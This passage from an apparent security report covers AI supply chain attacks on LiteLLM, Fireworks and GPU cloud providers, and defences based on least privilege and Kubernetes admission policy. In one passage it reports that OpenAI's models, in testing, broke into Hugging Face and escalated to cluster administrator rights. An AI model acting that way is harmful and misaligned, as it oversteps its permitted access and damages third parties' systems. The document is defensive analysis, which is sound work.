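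Accidental flaws and malicious code also need different remedies. Updating quickly is usually the best response to an accidental flaw, but it is also how malicious code tends to arrive. Removing a malicious package after its code has run is not enough, because the attacker still has whatever the code copied.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the site comes in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. PyPI gets about 700 to 800 new projects a day, so its staff can't examine them all closely. A developer can avoid many of these fakes by checking the name, but that doesn't help when attackers put malware in a package the developer already uses, or when two packages have the same name.

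In late 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. It had the same name as a dependency that PyTorch's developers published, along with preview versions of their framework, through their own package index. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) explains that pip gave priority to the PyPI copy when it searched both indexes, so people who installed the preview got the attacker's package. That package collected usernames, environment variables and files from users' home directories.

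This attack is called *dependency confusion*. Pip identified the package by its name and did not check who had published it, so the attacker didn't need to steal anything from PyTorch's developers.

Attackers can also get in through a project's build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish each new version. Smith and Ingram describe errors in the settings of TensorFlow's pipeline that would have let an attacker create malicious TensorFlow releases. Researchers found those errors and published them in 2024. At LiteLLM, attackers found a way into the pipeline before researchers did.

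### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library and AI gateway that users install about 15 to 20 million times a week. The March attack began with Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner, Trivy, which a hacking group called TeamPCP had compromised. According to Datadog Security Labs, the same campaign also passed through npm (the main store of JavaScript packages) and the security company Checkmarx.

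LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy to look for vulnerabilities without specifying a version, so it installed the compromised one. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. The attackers could therefore read those credentials through the scanner, which only needed to read code.

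On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. They did not alter the main branch of the source code, so a user who reviewed the project's code on GitHub would not have found the malicious code. PyPI accepted the uploads because the credentials were genuine, and users' package managers then installed the malicious versions as ordinary updates.

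According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and SSH keys, which give access to other machines. It sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware could also spread to Kubernetes clusters.

The attack did not depend on a programming error in LiteLLM. If the compromised Trivy scanner had run in its own environment, without the publishing credentials, it could not have stolen them there. LiteLLM has since divided its pipeline into isolated environments and begun replacing the permanent credentials with short-lived ones.

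FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes the discovery to a bug that made the malware keep starting new processes until the machine crashed. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Containers do little to stop this kind of theft. The malware only has to read the credentials available to its own process and send them out, so it doesn't need to escape to the host. The attackers can then use them from their own computers. A container does keep the malware away from credentials elsewhere on the host, which it could probably read if it ran directly on a developer's laptop.

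### Exposure time, downloads and victims

LiteLLM reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but it gives no download count and names no victims. PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, and it counts more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes fits the number of downloads better than 40 minutes does. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would bring about 68,000 downloads of all versions, far fewer than the 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. Over PyPI's longer period, 119,000 downloads is about 780 a minute. PyPI concludes from this that 40–50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest.

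LiteLLM says its official container image was safe because its developers had pinned the version of every package in it. Users of the company's cloud service were also unaffected.

Download counts can also overstate the number of victims, because an automated build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and malware that lands on a machine without credentials has little to steal. Mercor, which hires experts to help train AI models, is one confirmed victim. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also works with Anthropic. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, but it probably could not have counted them itself.

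SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack exposed 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK cautions that it reconstructed who was exposed and that the figures need independent checking. The pipelines outnumber the downloads by more than three to one, so most of them can't have fetched a malicious version from PyPI. Some may have used a stored copy, but CloudSEK may also have included pipelines that could have installed the malware but didn't.

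Such a campaign can keep going even if only a small share of downloads reach real victims, because some developers' machines hold credentials for publishing other packages. If one in 10,000 of the March downloads reached such a machine, the attackers would have been able to infect about 12 more packages. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, malicious versions of telnyx, a package for telephone services, appeared on PyPI and stayed there for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI traces both attacks to credentials that leaked through Trivy.

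### The separate attack of October 2026

LiteLLM's second compromise began on 27 May 2026, when someone mistakenly published a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. According to Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, LiteLLM's staff quickly removed the file and identified the keys in it that they needed to cancel, but never cancelled the master key.

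An attacker used it on 10 October. The agent tool needed access to GitHub to propose changes to LiteLLM's code. LiteLLM had given it a token from the account that owned the company's GitHub organisation, and the attacker took that token. With owner access to every repository, the attacker then ran jobs that collected more credentials, including tokens from two engineers.

The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository, but could not get the necessary approval. The attacker got around this with the owner's token, because an owner can turn off the approval rules. Publishing normally required a further approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to release updates more often, so any one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers'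 tokens and used one for each step.

Wang concedes that the owner's token could have removed the device rule anyway. LiteLLM had several controls on its releases, but one credential could disable them all, which makes this an unusually clear case of common-cause failure.

LiteLLM's own pipeline published the malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October, so the release would probably have passed a check that it came from the official pipeline. The pipeline also sent it to the project's container registries, so users who had been safe in March because they ran the official image could have been exposed in October if they updated while the malicious version was available.

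Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release, Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

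| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First weakness | A compromised scanner in the build pipeline | A published key that LiteLLM had not cancelled |
| Excess privilege | The scanner could read publishing credentials | An agent tool had the organisation owner's token |
| Route to users | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's own pipeline, to PyPI and container registries |
| Time on PyPI | About two and a half hours by PyPI's count | About 1 hour and 43 minutes |
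| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, newsletter, 30 November 2026) lists a LiteLLM supply chain attack among the events of "the last few weeks". This is most likely the October attack, which was then less than six weeks old. There is no sign of a third compromise in November.

### Flaws in code that never runs

Many developers object that counts of vulnerable packages exaggerate the danger. A package may contain hundreds of functions, and a program may use only two of them. If the flaw is in a function the program never calls, an outsider's request can't trigger it. Security researchers call such a flaw *unreachable*.

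Suppose a scanner finds known flaws in 40 of a server's 500 packages. The server might load 25 of those 40, call the faulty function in 8, and pass data from outsiders to that function in 3. An attacker could then use three of the flaws, and an operator who treated all 40 as equally urgent would waste most of the effort.

Reachability tools start from the places where a program begins running and follow each function to the functions it calls. If no path leads to the faulty function, the tool reports the flaw as unreachable. Cesarano and Monperrus counted packages and lines without checking reachability, so their totals don't show how many accidental flaws an attacker could use. The earlier illustrative figure of 68% a year assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance for each package. If only a tenth of the packages were reachable, that figure would fall to about 11%.

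For accidental flaws, the objection is mostly right, although a tool can wrongly report a flaw as unreachable. Python programs often choose which function to call at runtime, for example when a setting names a plugin, and a tool that only reads the code may miss the call. It may also miss calls from Python into C++ libraries, which AI frameworks use for most of their arithmetic. Operators can also be wrong about what they use, as some Triton users may have been about its Python backend.

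The objection fails for malicious packages, because the attacker decides when the code runs. In LiteLLM 1.82.7, one of the two bad versions from March, the malicious code was in the gateway part of the package, so a program that used only the library might never have loaded it. The other version, 1.82.8, also used a Python startup feature. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* explains that this feature runs code without any program importing it. Microsoft found that the October malware also ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. On a machine running only such programs, a reachability tool could have correctly reported LiteLLM as unused, and the malware would still have stolen the credentials there.

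Trivy would have been even harder to find this way. It was never part of the product LiteLLM's users installed, so no path through LiteLLM's code led to it. To find that risk, somebody would have had to examine what the build pipeline ran and which credentials each step could read.

The total number of packages is therefore a better guide to the risk of malicious code than to the risk of accidental flaws. The number of people and systems that can publish those packages would be an even better guide to the risk of malicious code. If one maintainer's account can publish 50 packages, a thief who steals its credentials can infect all 50. A package that needs two people's approval is harder to infect, as long as no single credential can remove that requirement.

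## Credentials, gateways and shared cloud infrastructure

An attacker who gets into an AI gateway can often do more harm with its stored keys than with the machine it runs on. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, Microsoft, August 2026) describes attacks on three exposed AI services, including a LiteLLM gateway. Unlike the malicious LiteLLM releases, which arrived as software updates, this attack probably came in through the running gateway.

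### Attacks on LiteLLM gateways

Microsoft's researchers think the attackers likely got in by chaining two flaws, CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-48710, in a gateway reachable from outside. The evidence was consistent with this but didn't prove it. The researchers are more definite about what happened next. The attackers ran droppers, small programs that install other malware, and collected whatever secrets the running gateway could read. They also took data from its PostgreSQL database, installed software to mine cryptocurrency and made changes to help them keep access.

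Besides the model providers' keys, a gateway usually holds a password for its own database. LiteLLM can use that database to track the keys it issues to its own users. Encrypting the stored keys protects them if somebody steals a copy of the database, but the gateway has to decrypt them to use them, so an attacker who controls the gateway can usually still get them.

According to Microsoft, the attackers wanted credentials, computing power and lasting access to the host. But the activity it describes used the gateway's own permissions, which were enough to steal the keys, so it isn't evidence of a container escape.

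Updating the gateway fixes the vulnerability, but stolen keys keep working until someone cancels them. Criminals resell the access these keys give to AI models, a practice known as *LLMjacking*. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Charges of $100,000 a day would reach that total in ten days, whereas a $2,000 daily cap set by the model provider on the stolen key would have limited them to at most $20,000 over the same period.

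Other services collect keys in the same way. Braintrust makes software that monitors its customers' AI applications. On 4 May 2026 it discovered suspicious activity in one of its Amazon cloud accounts, which held secrets for connecting to AI models. Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, reports that the company locked the account and told customers to replace their keys. Customers had to respond to a break-in at an account they didn't control and may not have known about.

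### From one machine to a cluster

Programs need identities, called service accounts, to use other services without a person logging in. Kubernetes can put a service account's token inside a container, where the program uses it to send requests to the control plane. An attacker who breaks into the container can use the token too. It is of little use if the account can only read its own settings, but if an administrator has allowed the account to start containers anywhere in the cluster, the attacker can probably take over every host.

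On a *flat* network, any machine can open a connection to any other. An attacker who controls one machine can then search all the others for old software or services with no login. The attacker can also reach services that are shielded from the internet, such as the message channels in vLLM or a Ray cluster without a token.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by OpenAI's models during testing, shows how quickly attackers can expand their initial access. According to a timeline by Nanos and colleagues, on 9 July AI agents tricked a program that processes datasets into revealing the credentials and source code it had access to. The agents used these to design a second attack, which let them run their own code on the machines that process datasets. Thirteen hours later, on 11 July, they had administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack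 on 13 July.

How the agents moved between clusters isn't public. But Hugging Face had no *admission policy* on the cluster to refuse containers with full privileges or access to the host's files. The control plane applies these policies before it accepts a new container. Without a rule against such containers, permission to start a container is nearly equivalent to root access on the host.

### The Fireworks breaches

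Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, was breached twice in October 2026. Reports often date the breach to November, when its full extent became public.

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the intruder used the credentials to read the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, where some customers had stored API keys and tokens. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, it reported that the intruder had also reached billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

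The second breach came through an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines and had a security incident on 23 October. The next day an intruder used that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program there, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who put the number of files in the tens of thousands.

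Fireworks has linked the first breach to a criminal group that sells access to AI models. It has not explained how the group got the internal credentials, which may have come from a software flaw, a tricked employee or an earlier leak. The case is therefore better evidence of what attackers can reach with stolen credentials than of how they get them.

Fireworks found no sign that the attackers had reached its inference service. 杨 (2026) notes in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that this service retains no customer data by default, which would leave few old prompts to steal. Customers usually can't verify such promises. In their November newsletter, Nanos and colleagues mention a finding that several inference providers, which they don't name, were not honouring their zero-retention promises, and that the model marketplace OpenRouter had delisted 125 endpoints advertised as zero-retention.

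### How the breach reached Cursor, Uber and Notion

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of past coding sessions that it was allowed to use for training models, mostly from 2025. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how an attacker used that key to copy the records. A few of them contained credentials that should have been removed. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's business software, and found archived source code, customer support conversations and more credentials.

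One of the stolen credentials gave access to the cache that supplied extensions to Cursor's users. On 29 October the attacker used it to put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users could have received the malicious copies in the 11 hours before it removed them.

The key Cursor gave to Fireworks was read-only, and that restriction worked, but the attacker could read passwords in the data and use them to make changes elsewhere. A graph of the blast radius therefore needs an arrow from each set of files to every account whose credentials it contains. Cursor reports that the records exposed API credentials for fewer than 0.01% of its customers, though an attacker may need only one useful credential.

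The Cursor editor itself was not compromised. Cursor ships it from a separate code-hosting system, which the attacker never accessed, and the signing keys for its releases were not exposed. Malicious updates to the editor would have put far more than 5,000 users at risk.

Fireworks' own credentials gave access to Uber's data. According to David, an attacker used them on 7 October to read driver's licence details from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* says instead that the data was in Uber's account with Fireworks. The location affects who could have stopped the theft, because Uber could have limited where the credentials worked from if the environment was its own, but would have had fewer options in an account at Fireworks.

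The theft happened a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials, so at least one credential apparently still worked. Uber learned of the theft on 9 October and cut its data connections. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) counts about 7,870 people in notices from three states. Uber has not published a total and has found no misuse of the data.

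In Notion's case, Fireworks held the data itself. Notion makes software for notes and documents, and had Fireworks classify its users' AI chats for a feature called Insights. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the timeline. On 2 November, Fireworks reported that a small dataset had been stolen. It turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next day and deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks the day after, but this couldn't recover data that had already been stolen. On 6 November, Notion learned that real customer data might be involved too, and two days later it found chat transcripts in the affected files.

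The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most had no label showing who wrote them. Notion still advises affected customers to replace any password or key they pasted into a chat.

| Customer | What the attacker used | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Coding sessions, business tools and an extension cache |
| Uber | Fireworks' credentials | Driver's licence details of at least 7,870 people |
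| Notion | Access to data stored at Fireworks | AI chat transcripts |

All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them. Notion, for example, could have lost its data in either breach.

### What SemiAnalysis tested

Customers can rarely check how well a cloud provider separates them from each other. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates companies renting out GPUs, tried to check this while preparing its next ratings. For the audit, published on 30 August 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters at 25 providers in depth from April to July. They also ran lighter tests at other companies.

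The auditors looked only for publicly known flaws, some more than three years old, and for configuration mistakes. They discovered no new vulnerabilities. They told every provider what they had found and, before publishing, either checked the fixes themselves or got written confirmation.

### Code execution between two tenants

The most serious finding was at a provider that used vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. The tenants' containers still ran on machines in one underlying cluster. The auditors, using their own account, could see the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the physical hosts.

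They then found that the software on the cluster, including the NVIDIA GPU Operator, was more than two years out of date. The rules that should have blocked network traffic between tenants by default were not working properly. Every machine's *kubelet*, the program that starts containers on instructions from the control plane, also had an address reachable from the internet.

Together these gave the auditors three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials or run code in its containers. They built one of the attacks in an afternoon and used it successfully against a second account of their own, which the provider had set up for the purpose. This shows that a tenant could have attacked other tenants, although nobody has reported that one did.

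One of those neighbours sold access to open models, partly through OpenRouter. Its customers had no contract with the GPU provider and might never have heard of it, but other tenants could have read their prompts, and an attacker could have changed the answers. Some coding agents run the commands in a model's answer without asking for approval, so an altered answer could have let the attacker run commands on a developer's computer.

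The provider fixed the problems after the auditors followed up several times over a few months. It did so mostly by updating vCluster and following its maker's recommendations.

### vCluster's reply

vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) accepts the findings and blames the provider. The software has a mode called Shared Nodes, in which each tenant gets its own control plane but shares machines with others. The company considers this acceptable for teams within one business. For customers who need strong separation, its documentation recommends Private Nodes, a mode that gives each tenant its own machines. The provider had used Shared Nodes anyway.

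The company also says cloud providers often misjudge this arrangement. A separate control plane stops one tenant from changing another's settings, but it can't stop a container escape on a machine they share. Even with Private Nodes, operators have to separate the tenants' networks.

vCluster has a commercial interest in the advice, since it sells products for running Private Nodes. The dates also make its defence a little weaker. Private Nodes became generally available in August 2025, and the provider's software was already more than two years old when the auditors tested it in 2026. If that included vCluster itself, the provider had probably built its service before the recommended mode existed. It was still a mistake to put strangers on shared machines, and a worse one to leave them there for years without updates. But the provider may not have had Private Nodes as an option when it made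 the original choice.

### A monitoring key that could read every tenant's data

At another provider, the auditors' dashboard for monitoring their four machines also showed a machine belonging to someone else. The provider corrected the display, but the auditors then found that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's metrics and logs. The dashboard hid other tenants' data, but the database behind it did not restrict access by tenant.

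This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. The dashboard served one tenant but used the provider's authority, so a single wrong setting was enough to show the tenant somebody else's data. If each tenant's dashboard had used a key that could read only that tenant's data, the same mistake would have been harmless.

The other tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The auditors' list of what they could see includes how busy each GPU was, project names, how many requests inference servers were handling, and firewall measurements, but no models or prompts. The information would still help an attacker choose a target, and it revealed some tenants' administration servers. Those servers may have had a known flaw, but the auditors didn't test for it because they didn't own them.

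### Network partitions and 532 visible endpoints

Many GPU clusters have a second, very fast network called InfiniBand, which the machines use to exchange data during training. Providers divide it into partitions so that each tenant sees only its own machines. Membership in a partition depends on a *partition key*.

One provider had created a new partition for the auditors but left the default one active, so the auditors could list 532 hostnames and other endpoints on the network, some of which included other customers' names. They stopped there and told the provider to remove the default partition and change a second key that protects the network's central directory. The auditors saw machine names but did not read the machines' data, so the finding is evidence of a failed boundary between customers, not of a breach.

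This test appears to date from November 2025, before the main round. The provider's marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or soften the sentence about the endpoints, and said engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the month of the test.

At a second provider, the auditors' four machines belonged to both a private partition and the default one. The auditors could find 80 machines on the network but couldn't run a basic connection test between their own four. The provider had also failed to set the key that prevents a rogue machine from reconfiguring the network. It said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing the setup. On the same cluster, one of the provider's keys gave root on every host, so an attacker who stole that key would not have needed to exploit the network error.

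### Old toolkits still in service

In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23266, the Container Toolkit flaw in which a hook inherits settings from a tenant's image. Nine to twelve months later, the auditors' test for the flaw still escaped from containers at several providers. But each time it ended up in a virtual machine, and the auditors went no further.

They also compared software versions with the minimum that vendors' security bulletins recommend. In one comparison, a provider with a low "Bronze" rating failed all four checks, which covered CUDA, runc, Docker and its network card firmware. Its Docker version was in the range affected by CVE-2026-41567, which can let a malicious container run code as root on the host. Microsoft's Azure, rated "Gold", passed the checks for runc and the Container Toolkit on its Kubernetes service, but its NVIDIA driver was too old.

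A failed version check shows that a patch is missing, but an attacker may be unable to use the flaw in that setup. The toolkit test is stronger evidence because the auditors ran the escape and got root.

Only a few of the providers tracked security bulletins automatically. Most of the others updated on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often.

### Network cards that tenants could reach

Many GPU servers contain an NVIDIA BlueField card, which connects the server to the network and is also a small computer with its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. Providers use these cards to run firewalls and keep tenants' networks apart. Because the rules run on the card instead of in the server's operating system, a tenant with root on the server shouldn't be able to change them.

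By default, however, the card trusts the server's administrator and keeps a private management link open to the server. That makes sense in a company's own data centre, but when a provider rents out a whole machine, the tenant is the administrator and gets a path to the card that is supposed to confine them. NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes the link.

In early checks at a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found the link open on at least one host. They warn that a tenant might interfere with the rules that separate it from other tenants, or leave altered software on the card. Providers normally wipe a server's disks before renting it to the next customer, but this doesn't erase the card, so the altered software would remain.

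The auditors don't report taking over a card. They mention CVE-2025-23299, a memory error in a management interface of these cards, as one flaw such a tenant might exploit, but NVIDIA's public advisory doesn't identify the open link as the affected part. The auditors therefore found a dangerous configuration on at least one machine but didn't demonstrate the rest of the attack.

### How common these failures are

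The audit can't be used to estimate how common these failures are. It leaves most of the providers unnamed and doesn't give the number that failed each test, using phrases such as "multiple providers" and "at least one" host. The findings about the shared Kubernetes cluster and the monitoring key each come from a single provider. Even if the 25 providers were a random sample, one failure among them would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.1% and 20%.

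The clusters were not a random sample. Providers supplied them for SemiAnalysis to rate and had a reason to choose well-kept ones, so ordinary customers may get worse. But the cluster with 80 visible machines was unfinished and may have been worse than what that provider normally rents out.

SemiAnalysis sells research on the companies it audited, and a report of alarming failures is good publicity for that business. It also has unusual power over those companies. When a provider was slow to respond or hostile, the auditors took further steps, such as telling the provider's customers and investors. SemiAnalysis's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the article's sweeping title, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, which would need a count of failures to support it. The individual findings are better supported. vCluster confirmed the worst of them after working with the provider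 concerned, even though the case reflected badly on a service built with vCluster's own software.

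## Least privilege

LiteLLM's vulnerability scanner could read publishing credentials, and one GPU provider's monitoring dashboard had a key to every tenant's data. Neither needed that much access to do its job. The standard remedy is *least privilege*. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of the paper's eight design principles. Levchenko (2017) still taught them in *CSE 127*, a computer security course at the University of California, San Diego.

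Saltzer and Schroeder expected two benefits from least privilege. An accident or error does less damage, because the program can reach less. Privileged programs also have fewer ways to affect each other, so anyone investigating the misuse of a privilege has fewer programs to check. An attacker therefore has fewer useful programs to break into, and can reach less from each one.

The paper also recommends refusing access unless a rule grants it, an idea it credits to E. Glaser in 1965. If an administrator makes a mistake in a rule that grants access, a legitimate user can't get in and complains. A mistake in a rule that blocks access can let an intruder in, and nobody may notice during normal use.

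### Limits inside the container

Docker runs a container's processes as root by default, but an inference server rarely needs root access. If the server runs as an ordinary user, an attacker who takes it over can't change files owned by root, and would have few rights on the host after some kinds of container escape.

Linux offers *user namespaces* for programs that only work as root. Such a program is root inside the container, but the host's kernel treats it as an ordinary user. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that this may weaken security, because containers already offer poor protection against kernel flaws. One likely reason is that root in a user namespace can use parts of the kernel that ordinary users can't, such as the code that configures networks, and an attacker can exploit any flaws there.

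Operators can reduce that risk by taking away some of root's powers. Linux divides these into about 40 *capabilities*, which are unrelated to the tokens Hardy proposed. One capability lets a program change who owns a file, and another lets it listen on low-numbered network ports. Most inference servers need none of them. A seccomp filter can also block requests to the kernel that the server never makes, which keeps an attacker from reaching some flawed kernel code.

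Making the container's files read-only would have helped in one of the three attacks that Gund and Maniath investigated. The target was RAGFlow, a program that uses a language model to answer questions from a company's documents. The attackers changed its startup files so that it would copy any provider keys users added later and send them out. Read-only files would have prevented that change, although the attackers could still have tampered with the running program until its next restart.

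The third target was Kestra, a tool for running automated workflows. The attackers probably got in through a flaw in its login. They then used Docker's control socket, which was inside Kestra's container, to read the settings of other containers, where programs often keep passwords and keys. This required no flaw in Docker. Wiz used the same kind of socket to take control of the host in its attack using CVE-2024-0132, so the socket should almost never be inside a container.

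### Accounts, keys and network rules

Each service should have its own account, so that stolen credentials give an attacker only that service's access. For AI gateways, Gund and Maniath recommend giving each team its own key with a spending limit and restricting the gateway's database account to what it needs. They also advise keeping the model providers' keys in a secret store instead of the gateway's environment variables. An attacker who controls the gateway can still fetch the keys it uses, but a secret store can log each request and deny access to any other keys.

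SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and closer monitoring of the accounts that programs use. Short-lived credentials work well against delayed attacks. The attacker used LiteLLM's master key 136 days after someone published it by mistake, so even a 90-day expiry would have made it useless.

Key expiry protects less against an attacker who is still inside a service, because the service keeps receiving new keys. An automated attacker can also do a lot before a key expires. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events in the July intrusion. That is an average of about 180 an hour over the four days from 9 to 13 July.

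Network rules should also refuse connections by default. For each service, the operator lists which machines may connect to it and which addresses it may contact. Rules on incoming connections would have stopped outsiders from reaching Ray's job service and the message channels that Oligo found in inference servers.

Restricting outgoing connections makes it harder to steal data and download malware. In the attack on the LiteLLM gateway, the malware could use any of three tools to send out stolen secrets, in case one was missing or blocked. Removing one tool from the container would not have stopped the theft, but a rule that allowed connections only to the model providers could have blocked all three.

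Attackers can get around such rules by hiding data in the names they look up through DNS, the internet's address system, so Gund and Maniath advise filtering and logging those lookups as well. In the Kestra attack, some of the collected data went into Kestra's own storage. The attackers could probably have retrieved it through the same interface they used to get in, without the container opening an outgoing connection.

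Least privilege applies to the cloud provider's staff too. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI labs rent whole machines and generally limit the provider to read-only access to their systems.

### Admission policy in Kubernetes

Whoever starts a container can choose most of the restrictions on it, so an attacker with permission to start containers can leave those restrictions out. *Pod security*, a guide to Kubernetes, distinguishes the restrictions that users choose for their own containers from the minimum that the cluster enforces.

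Kubernetes enforces that minimum through admission policy. When someone asks to start a *pod*, a group of one or more containers that run together, the control plane checks the pod's settings against the policy and rejects the whole pod if any container violates it. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three policy levels.

| Level | Main rules | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | None | Infrastructure software that trusted staff manage |
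| Baseline | No privileged containers; no access to the host's files or namespaces; no added capabilities outside a list of 13; no turning off the seccomp filter | Ordinary applications |
| Restricted | All Baseline rules; no root user; at most one capability; a seccomp filter for every container; fewer types of storage | Security-critical applications and less trusted users |

Even Baseline includes the rules that were missing from Hugging Face's cluster in July 2026, and the company lists stricter admission controls among its fixes.

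Administrators choose a level for each named section of the cluster. A section without a level normally has no restrictions, the opposite of the default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

Admission policy covers only requests that go through the control plane. An attacker with root on a host can start containers there directly, and one with cluster administrator rights can change the policy. The three Pod Security Standards levels also don't limit service accounts, storage keys or network connections, and even Restricted doesn't require a read-only root filesystem.

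### Removing permissions one at a time

Suppose a company runs 40 services in one cluster with no admission policy. One service is an inference server for a single model. To save time, its developers gave it an account that can start containers anywhere in the cluster and a permanent key that can read and change all 60 models in the company's storage. The server can also connect to any internet address. An attacker finds a flaw that lets them run code in the server's container.

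| Server's permissions | What the attacker can reach |
|---|---|
| Original permissions | The server's model and prompts; every host and all 40 services; all 60 stored models, to read or replace; any internet address |
| Account can read only the server's own settings | The server's model and prompts; all 60 stored models, to read or replace; any internet address |
| Storage key can also read only one model, and expires after an hour | The server's model and prompts; any internet address |
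| Outgoing connections also go only to the model store | The server's model and prompts, with no direct way to send them out |

After the first change, the attacker may still have a way into other services. If some of the stored models are pickle files, the attacker could replace one and run code in any other service that loads it. The developers have to make the storage key read-only to close that route.

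The order of the changes matters too. If the developers had restricted outgoing connections first and left the account's permissions unchanged, the attacker could have started another container in a part of the cluster without that restriction.

Even after all three changes, an attacker who broke in by sending requests to the server can get stolen data out in the replies. A user's prompt would probably fit in one reply. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes and would take about 39 hours to send at one megabyte a second, so an operator who monitors traffic would have a good chance of noticing the transfer. But no permission setting can hide the model and prompts from an attacker who controls the server, because the server needs both to generate replies.

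### How the controls would have affected earlier cases

The next table compares four groups of controls with flaws and attacks from earlier sections. "Stop" means the control would probably have prevented the main harm, and "limit" means it would have reduced the harm or made the attack harder. These judgements rely on published accounts, some of which leave out important details.

| Case | Limits inside the container | Admission policy | Narrow accounts and keys | Network rules |
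|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 | Would limit | Would not help | Would limit | Would not help |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Would not help | Would not help | Would limit | Would not help |
| NHN Cloud breach | Would not help | Would not help | Would limit | Would limit |
| PwnEscape and GPUThor | Would not help | Would not help | Would limit | Would not help |
| Triton chain | Would limit | Would not help | Would limit | Would limit |
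| ShadowMQ and ShadowRay | Would limit | Would not help | Would limit | Would stop |
| LiteLLM releases, March 2026 | Would not help | Would not help | Would stop | Would limit |
| LiteLLM release, October 2026 | Would not help | Would not help | Would stop | Would limit |
| LiteLLM gateway attack | Would limit | Would not help | Would limit | Would limit |
| Kestra attack, theft of other containers' secrets | Would stop | Would stop, on Kubernetes | Would limit | Would stop |
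| Hugging Face intrusion | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit |
| Cursor's data at Fireworks | Would not help | Would not help | Would limit | Would limit |
| Monitoring key for every tenant | Would not help | Would not help | Would stop | Would not help |

Limiting the permissions of accounts and keys would have helped in every case, though often only by leaving fewer secrets for the attacker to find. Admission policy would have helped in only two cases, because most of the attackers didn't need to start a container with special access.

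### When a privileged program on the host fails

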